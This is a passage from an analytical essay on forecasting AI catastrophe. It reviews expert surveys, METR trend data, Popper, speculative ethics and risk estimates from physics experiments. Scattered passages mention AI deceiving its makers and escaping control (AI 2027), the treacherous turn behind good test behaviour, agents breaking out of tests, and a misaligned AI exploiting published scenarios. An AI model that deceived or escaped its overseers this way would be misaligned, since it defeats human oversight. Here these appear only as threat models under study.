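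Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", such as those asking respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists.

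If many sceptics react as Dietterich did, the people who answer will be more worried than those who don't. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest survey and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. If the mean among those who replied was 18.3%, and everyone who ignored the invitation would have said 1%, the mean for the whole group would be 0.1 × 18.3 + 0.9 × 1, or about 2.7%, and the median would be 1%.

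Nothing shows that the non-respondents were so calm. In the 2023 survey, most of the groups compared had responded at similar rates, which counts against some kinds of bias. But the researchers could only compare people by traits they already knew, and they didn't know the non-respondents' views on extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have made people underrate the survey's methods, perhaps because AI Impacts described them too briefly. Bias could also run in the other direction. The latest survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to find participants.

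Older and smaller surveys show how much the choice of respondents can matter. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups about the long-run effects of machines that could do most human jobs. Among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% replied, and they gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%. Among the 100 most cited authors in AI, only 29% replied, and their average was 8%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher mean, 50.5%, from a Harvard audience surveyed before an event on AI risk. Its members had chosen to attend, and they answered a slightly different question from the one the researchers were asked.

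Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half the AI researchers in a November 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can reasonably hold that view whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 2% or 20%, so it doesn't help to decide between the figures. These surveys are good evidence that worry about AI is common among people who build it, but poor evidence of the size of the risk, since nobody has shown that publishing papers on machine learning makes a person good at predicting catastrophes.

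### Predictions old enough to check

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973. Of these, 17% expected machines to show adult human intelligence in 20 years, which was far too early. When asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. The disagreement is therefore at least half a century old and predates most of the evidence that people now cite on either side.

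In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected old predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom write that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away, no matter when people are asked. That the predicted date has kept moving later is good evidence that the earlier forecasters had little to go on, but it doesn't show that the latest ones are wrong. Cautious forecasts can fail too. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI, 41% of voters said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said that it would take more than 50 years. Both answers look much bolder in 2026 than they did then.

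Careful long-range forecasts with probabilities are rarer. Tetlock and colleagues graded some in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Astral Codex Ten calls this study the "lone bright spot" in research on long-range forecasting. The study shows that expertise can improve forecasts even decades ahead, at least where change is slow and there are earlier cases to learn from. Nuclear weapons offered such cases, because by 1988 many countries had considered building a bomb and a few had succeeded.

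The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made a much bolder forecast that has been tested over a much shorter period. Its predictions for the months after publication were unusually specific. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At the slower pace, a development that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years.

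Soon afterwards the group moved some of its forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his even-odds date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. He uses the term for AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. One of his reasons for the change was new data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

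The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they deserve credit for making predictions that anyone could check. The predictions did not fully come true, but they were more accurate than critics who called the scenario science fiction might have expected. These results cover only the early part of the scenario, in which AI models improve and companies spend more on them. The later events, in which a misaligned system deceives its makers and eventually escapes their control, depend on what goals such a system would have, and a correct forecast of test scores provides very little evidence for them.

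## Why technologies that do not yet exist resist prediction

Forecasters may do badly on AI simply because they need more practice or better methods. But the philosopher Karl Popper thought that no method could predict events that depend on new knowledge.

### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws from which a social scientist can foretell its course, as some Marxists claimed to do. He first read the work as a paper in 1936. In the preface to the 1957 book he set out a short argument that he thought refuted the belief outright:

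1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's premise that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history is hard to deny, but that influence is not total. Demographers know roughly how many 60-year-olds there will be in 2050, because those people are already 36. Popper allowed for this by restricting his conclusion to developments that new knowledge might influence. He also accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast that a cap on rents will cause a shortage of flats. A forecast about superintelligence depends on discoveries that nobody has made, so these exceptions help it little.

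Popper argued that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge, because if we could work out today what we will discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a person will soon invent the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the prophet describes the rim, the spokes and the axle, and in doing so invents it. Popper also claimed to have proved, more generally, that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it would get the answer only by producing the result. He held that the same was true of a society of predictors working together.

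The proof convincingly shows that we can't predict the content of a discovery, but a forecaster often needs to know much less. Someone tired of dragging logs could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move them, without thinking of a wheel. The argument that we cannot predict a superintelligence has the same gap, because a beginner who can't foresee the chess program's moves can still predict that it will win.

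### Moonshine

The best-known example of both the difficulty and the exception comes from September 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford spoke in Leicester about work at his Cambridge laboratory. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms there by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed. Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine".

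Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in *The Times*. He later recalled that it irritated him when an expert said something could not be done, and that a way to do it came to him at a traffic light in London. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the first reaction would cause two more, those would cause four, and after 80 doublings more than a million billion billion atoms would have reacted.

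Leo Szilard began applying for patents on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element could sustain one, and his early candidates, including beryllium and indium, were wrong. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium splits. A team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction four years later.

Rutherford was right about the method he knew but wrongly assumed that better ones would not come along. Szilard foresaw an important use of a discovery more than five years before anyone made it, which counts against a strong reading of Popper. But his forecast was conditional. People could release atomic energy if a suitable element existed, and in 1933 nobody could say whether one did. H. G. Wells had even less to go on when he put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and he wrongly imagined that each bomb would keep exploding for weeks.

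Forecasters should also learn from predictions that failed. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference in Geneva that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. He too made his prediction without knowing how the problem would be solved. The sun had already shown that fusion was possible, yet 71 years later there is still no commercial fusion power station. Human brains similarly show that matter can be intelligent, but they don't show when anyone will build a machine that far exceeds them.

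### Extending a trend

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will solve a problem can still measure how fast they are getting closer. The best-known measurement of this kind for AI is METR's *time horizon*. METR has skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually works for much less than two hours.

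In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates of how long the horizon takes to double. These estimates depend heavily on which years are included. The right-hand column shows what each would imply if that rate of doubling continued for two more years.

| Years fitted | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 13-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 48-fold |
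| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 300-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take roughly five more doublings, which is 2.7 years at the slowest rate and 1.2 years at the fastest. Forecasters cannot tell from the data which rate to use, because a lasting change of pace and a temporary spurt look the same while they are happening.

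The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with a revised set of 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, although neither model had changed. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

A reanalysis from late November 2026 suggests that the estimated growth rate is nonetheless more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that doubles every horizon leaves it unchanged. But it could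 still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

By May 2026 the best models were almost too capable for the test to measure. Since then, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled it *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, with task length doubling about every four months on the earlier plot, which is close to the middle row of the table. Models did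 worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

It is unclear how well the trend predicts ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains, but the agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%).

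Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He estimates it at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the company's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if both measures grew at the fastest METR rate, real work would lag the benchmark by about 15 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the lag has no fixed length. His adjustment is open to dispute, and he has only a few months of data. The difference between 80% and 50% still matters, because how alarming the trend looks depends on how often a system must succeed to cause the feared harm. OpenAI's agents succeed almost half the time on tasks of two to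 four hours but are dependable only on very short ones.

### What the trend leaves out

Popper warned against treating a trend as a law. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and he thought people who extrapolate tend to forget that those conditions can change. AI may now be changing the conditions behind its own progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent from August to October at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, again with great uncertainty. Naam mentions the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

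If money is driving the acceleration, it should fade when the money runs short, but if AI is speeding up AI research, the pace could increase further. Outsiders can't tell which is happening because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

The report still strongly affected people who already feared the worst. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo saying that it seems the "intelligence explosion" will happen in 2027 after all. It also quotes Christiano, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine calls that timing an outlier even among people who worry about such things.

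A faster trend is a good reason to expect powerful systems sooner. Christiano's argument that such systems could lead to disaster also depends on three things that the trend does not measure.

Motives are one thing that tests of a model's abilities don't measure. A model that tries its best on a test gets the same score whether it would use its abilities to help people or to disempower them.

The uses of a technology are also hard to predict. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He also mentioned home computers and portable communications equipment. But he could not have predicted online fraud or social media's effects on elections by extrapolating the number of components.

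People also respond to forecasts. Chipmakers adopted Moore's forecast as a target and planned their investments around it, which helped make it true. A forecast of danger can instead prompt people to prevent what it predicts. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up significantly after the break-in at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether this is enough. A forecaster who extrapolates capability but holds safety work constant assumes that nobody else will notice the trend and respond to it.

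### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for a technology's effects to appear before dealing with them often fails. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know which changes it needs. By the time they find out, firms have built factories and customers have arranged their lives around it, so change is slow and expensive.

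Leaded petrol shows how entrenchment works, and also that the dilemma can understate the difficulty decision-makers face. American garages began selling it in 1923. Two years later the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban. By the 1970s engines and refineries depended on lead, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. Henderson had foreseen the harm while change was still easy, but on the evidence then available, nobody could distinguish his warning from those that would prove wrong.

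Collingridge advised against relying on foresight. He preferred decisions that are easy to reverse, with monitoring to catch mistakes early. This is sensible for most of what might go wrong with AI. It helps less with an existential catastrophe, which nobody can reverse, though it can still guide the choices that come before one. For example, a company that keeps the ability to withdraw a model can correct a mistake more easily than one that publishes the model's weights for anyone to copy.

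### From "if" to "then"

If waiting is risky, ethicists have a reason to think about technologies early. In "If and Then" (2007), an essay about nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to how they do this. In a typical argument, they say that *if* tiny machines could one day repair ageing cells, people might live for centuries, and *then* conclude that we must decide now how to prevent overpopulation. They introduce the machines as barely possible, but go on to treat them as a problem that has already arrived. Nordmann thought that this distracted people from existing technologies, because ethical concern is scarce and an imagined future can use it up.

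The mistake is to ignore the probability that the machines will exist at all. If they have a 5% chance of existing, and a 50% chance of causing overpopulation if they do, the overall chance that they cause overpopulation is 2.5%. A reader who forgets that the machines may never exist will worry as though it were 50%.

Carlsmith's six steps avoid the error because he gives his "if" a probability and multiplies by it. A newspaper would make the error if it quoted the Future Fund's 15% without mentioning that the figure assumes AGI is invented. So Nordmann's objection is a good test for a particular argument, but not a reason to distrust every argument that starts with an "if".

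Rebecca Roache replied to critics of speculative ethics in "Ethics, Speculation, and Values" (2008). She argued that whether a scenario is speculative is a red herring, and that ethicists should work on whatever does most to protect what is valuable. An unlikely future may deserve more attention than a likely one if more is at stake. Her other argument is that a rule against speculation would leave science without ethical guidance just when guidance could influence it. Someone also has to examine a far-fetched scenario before anyone can know that it is too far-fetched to examine. (A strict ban in 2015 would have covered AI agents that break out of their tests.)

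Roache is right that probability alone should not set priorities. But her standard requires some idea of how likely a scenario is and how much it would help to think about it, and people can make up both for a technology that nobody has invented. A version of Nordmann's complaint then applies to her standard too, since an ethicist can justify attention to almost anything by making the stakes large enough.

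Armin Grunwald, a physicist and philosopher who directs an institute for technology assessment in Karlsruhe, suggests studying visions of the future as evidence about the present. People make these visions out of their current knowledge, hopes and interests, and nobody can compare them with a future that hasn't happened. An analyst can still ask what a vision assumes, whose problems it leaves out, and whom it would persuade to spend money. This matters because visions affect research budgets and laws whether or not they come true.

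Read this way, Coxon's resignation post is evidence about what people inside Anthropic believe and how much they trust their employer. That evidence is useful even without a probability of extinction, but it doesn't tell anyone whether to expect extinction. Similarly, an analyst in 1934 could have correctly read Szilard's patent as a record of the hopes and fears of a refugee who admired H. G. Wells, and still missed that the chain reaction was going to work.

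### Incomplete lists

Even careful forecasters face unawareness, since they can only consider outcomes that occur to them. Suppose a forecaster lists three possible results of building a powerful AI system: it is beneficial (60%), it is a disappointment (35%), or its makers lose control and it causes a catastrophe (5%). Because these probabilities add up to 100%, the forecaster has given every other outcome a probability of zero without deciding to.

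Adding a *catch-all*, "something I haven't thought of", to the list still doesn't let the forecaster say how likely a catastrophe is, because some of the unlisted results might be catastrophes too. Suppose the catch-all gets 20% and the others shrink in proportion, to 48%, 28% and 4%. If one in a hundred of the unlisted results is a catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe is 4.2%. If half of them are, it is 14%. The estimate now depends more on results nobody can describe than on those the forecaster worked out carefully.

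Shrinking the listed probabilities in proportion is questionable. Some economists and philosophers have proposed as a general rule that when people become aware of a new possibility, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson reject this. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair, not that they are merely close. Then somebody points out that they might be planning his surprise birthday party, which he had not considered. This should make him doubt the affair more than the friendship, because it explains away the evidence for the affair.

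Something similar can happen with AI. An engineer who had never heard of the treacherous turn might take good behaviour in tests as strong evidence that a system is safe. Learning about it should lower the engineer's confidence that the system is safe much more than their confidence that it is openly dangerous, even without any new tests.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can nonetheless reason about the limits of their own awareness. Forecasters may not know what they have missed, but they can know that they are new to a subject or that similar lists have usually proved incomplete. They can therefore treat the catch-all as a real possibility and ask how their other credences might change as the list grows. Past surprises offer some guidance. An experienced drug company, for example, has a fair idea of how often trials reveal an effect that nobody looked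 for. Superintelligence has no such record, so forecasters can use Steele and Stefánsson's approach to justify leaving room for surprises, but not to determine how much room to leave.

### Scenarios for underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular procedure for making the list longer. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". The aim is to move events out of the last group before they happen.

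Their model is an exercise that the US government already requires of insurers. One scenario from its terrorism insurance programme describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres north-east. No such attack has happened, but each insurer has to estimate what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical bills.

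Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI. An agency writes a detailed scenario, such as one in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars. Underwriters then estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. The agency adds the results to its estimate of the total risk, publishes them and starts another scenario. A good scenario includes a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway case, a suspicious request to the AI system could prompt a check on laboratory supplies.

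The central formula multiplies frequency by average loss. Suppose the kinds of accident already observed happen once every ten years and cost £1 billion, which averages £0.1 billion a year. Suppose analysts writing scenarios identify another kind that would happen once a century and cost £50 billion, adding £0.5 billion a year. An analyst who doesn't speculate might notice only a fifth of this extra risk and estimate the total at £0.2 billion a year, compared with £0.6 billion using the full procedure.

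Carpenter and colleagues call the shortfall the unspeculative analyst's bias. But they measure it against their own procedure, and they assume the underwriters' errors about losses cancel out on average. If underwriters systematically exaggerate imagined disasters, the analyst who ignored them may be closer to the truth. The Atlanta exercise doesn't resolve this worry, because it relies on insurers mainly for losses, not for the chance of the attack. From experience, insurers know a good deal about the cost of an evacuated office block, but little about how often terrorists will build radioactive bombs, and even less about how often AI systems will escape control.

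Detail causes a further difficulty. It helps underwriters estimate a loss, but the chance of a bomb at that exact corner and hour is practically zero. The underwriters must therefore be judging a family of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide how wide the family is and make sure that no two families overlap, or the agency will count some risks twice.

The proposal does guard against alarmism by keeping the writers and the underwriters separate. Writers can imagine the worst because the underwriters will judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues admit that this works only if the underwriters stay calm. If a vivid story frightens them, one inflated estimate could push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban a technology. This risk is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it. They add that imagining the end of the world is not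 enough to justify the harshest rules, and that any such scenario must allow for how people would respond.

Carpenter and colleagues raise other objections to their own procedure. Writers may favour dramatic stories, or ones that resemble disasters they already know. One disaster can set off others, although the basic model treats them as independent. Terrorists could read the scenarios, and so could a misaligned AI, which might then choose a harm that its overseers had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, but publication is one of the steps in their procedure, and secrecy would stop other people from correcting and adding to the list.

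The insurance model has a more basic limit when the risk is extinction. Its formulas assume that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite. That is reasonable for a bomb in Atlanta, because people would survive to make claims and insurers would survive to pay them. An underwriter pricing human extinction would have to put a value on the whole human future, which nothing in the insurance business prepares anyone to do.

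## When the chance is small and the loss immense

Physicists have several times assessed whether an experiment could destroy the world, and each time concluded that the chance was tiny or zero. They could calculate from tested theories, which forecasters of AI catastrophe can't do. But even a careful calculation may contain a mistake, and when the calculated risk is small enough, the possibility of a mistake matters more than the result.

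### The risk that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a careful report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Write X for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

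Suppose the calculation gives 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is one in 10,000. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷.

The total chance is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the physicists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

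The correction makes little difference to moderate estimates. With the same chance of a flaw and the same risk given a flaw, a calculated risk of 10% would become 9.99%. The correction raises an estimate of one in a billion because almost any other number is higher, and it lowers estimates near 100% because almost any other number is lower. If Yudkowsky's 99.5% assumed that his argument was sound, allowing a 20% chance that it was flawed and a 10% risk of catastrophe if so would reduce his figure to about 82%. Huang's zero would rise, while Carlsmith's 5% could move either way, depending on the risk assumed if his argument was flawed.

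To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues look at how often experts make mistakes elsewhere. Journals in a large medical database retracted about six papers per 100,000, but a statistical model suggests the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on the dose.

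These rates come from other kinds of work and may not carry over to this one. Physicists under public scrutiny may check their work better than a tired nurse can, but they may also be combining dozens of steps, while the nurse has only one. Some errors in an argument are also no reason for alarm, such as one that makes the risk look ten times too high.

The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is. It depends on how the argument fails. If someone has confused two units and the result is off by a factor of 1,000, one in a billion becomes one in a million. If the underlying theory is wrong, readers have to fall back on whatever they would have believed without the calculation. The example's figure of one in 10,000 is therefore a judgement, and the total depends heavily on it. If it were one in 100, the total would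 be about one in 100,000, and if it were one in 100 million, the correction would almost disappear.

A second argument that doesn't share the original's weaknesses can help more than refining the original. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, that would cut the risk due to flaws from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰.

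### Bombs and colliders

Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could start an unstoppable nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues argued against this in a 1946 report. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their physics convincing but notes that they gave no numerical probability. They acknowledged that their argument could be flawed, mentioning a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they recommended further work.

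In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. By her account, Compton had decided to cancel the test if the chance of global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced this figure. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

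Multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill gives the *expected* number of deaths. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton seems to have regarded that as close to the acceptable limit during a war.

Los Alamos physicists got a different calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and colleagues point out that the designers understood the relevant theory and knew the stakes were high, yet their result was wrong by a factor of about two to four. An error of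 that size undermines a safety argument only if the margin of safety is similarly small, so the risk if an argument is flawed depends on how large an error its conclusion can withstand.

In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory started up its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), after a debate about whether its collisions could create *strange matter*. A clump of this hypothetical substance might convert every atomic nucleus it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or visibly turning stars into strange matter. They used this evidence to derive upper limits on the risk over the collider's planned ten years. One group's main limit was two in 100 million. The other group's limits ranged from two in 100 billion to one in 100,000, depending on how cautious its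 assumptions were.

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, argued that these limits were not reassuring. With six billion people on Earth, a limit of two in 100 million allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and one in 100,000 allows for up to 60,000. People who dislike risk should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the certain deaths of the expected number of people. The US government would surely not have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders. The leader of a CERN panel thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

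Kent also found that the physicists had misread their own figures. One group wrote that its result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as the group's upper limit, running it that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The other group withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent criticised them, though as far as he knew Brookhaven never sought new authorisation.

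None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. The limits are the largest risk that the survival of the Moon and stars can't rule out, and Kent says the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. He complained that physicists had presented the limits as sufficient without the theory.

Ord and colleagues also questioned the limit of two in 100 million because the physicists needed about 30 steps to reach it. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the cosmic ray argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to them even if such disasters were common. By then RHIC had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and calculated that the risk from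 accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out not to have hidden a danger.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined three arguments against the fear that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole. Several physical theories imply that any black hole it made would evaporate at once. Cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes without harming the Earth, so one that didn't evaporate could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which physicists also think unlikely. If it did lose its charge, it would either grow too slowly to consume the Earth in the planet's natural lifetime, or belong to a kind that would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. Each argument covers cases in which the others fail. Ord and colleagues praised this design but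 still wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to estimate the chance that the whole case was flawed.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists published no probability for a black hole disaster, though Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Such a figure can describe the risk only on the assumption that the physicists' argument is sound. If the argument had even a one in a trillion chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one in a trillion risk of disaster, the total risk would be about 10⁻²⁴, which is ten million billion times 10⁻⁴⁰.

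This makes Kent's own proposal difficult to meet. He started from British rules for nuclear waste, which set a target of about one in a million per year for accidents that might kill around five people. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from extinction would limit its risk to about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. But no argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low unless the risk would also be minute if the argument were flawed. Applied strictly, his standard could block any experiment for which somebody had imagined a disaster. Kent thinks it is premature to worry about this until someone identifies specific cases, and adds that some interesting experiments may have to wait.

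### The shuttle

Forecasts of a rocket failure are easier to check. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers gave the low ones. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

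NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' was. An official in 1986 had reason to worry without knowing which figure was right. If he gave the managers a 90% chance of being right and the engineers 10%, he should have put the risk at about 0.1% per flight, a hundred times the managers' figure. The disagreement over AI has a similar form, but there will be no series of 135 trials to resolve it.

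### Expected value and the mugger

Kent's comparison with 120 certain deaths applies the general rule of judging options by their *expected value*. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten for certain. *Expected utility theory* replaces these values with utilities, which can grow more slowly than the number of lives, so it can allow for a dislike of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, and lists unbounded value among the main challenges to it.

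*Pascal's mugging* illustrates this challenge. An unarmed stranger asks a woman for £10 and promises to use magic to create 10³⁰ happy lives in return. She puts the chance that he is telling the truth at one in 10²⁴. If she counts each happy life equally, the expected value of paying him is a million lives, so maximizing expected value would mean paying him. If she lowers the probability, he can promise more lives. To keep the expected value from rising, she would have to lower the probability at least in proportion to the number of lives he promises.

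A defender of the rule could say that some other stranger might create just as many lives if she refused to pay. Ord and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why nobody needs to worry that dropping a pencil will end the world. No known mechanism connects the pencil to a catastrophe, so not dropping it is equally likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. The mugger is a harder case, because his promise is at least very slight evidence that paying is better than refusing.

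In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back at least to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. Monton bases his argument partly on the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it comes up heads and wins £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds £1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, and someone who cared only about expected money would pay any price to play. But the chance of winning even £1,000 is only about one in 500, so such a person would very probably end up poor.

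People sometimes defend maximizing expected value on the grounds that it works well in the long run. Monton replies that we live only once, and that a human life is too short for us to expect a one in 10²⁴ chance to succeed.

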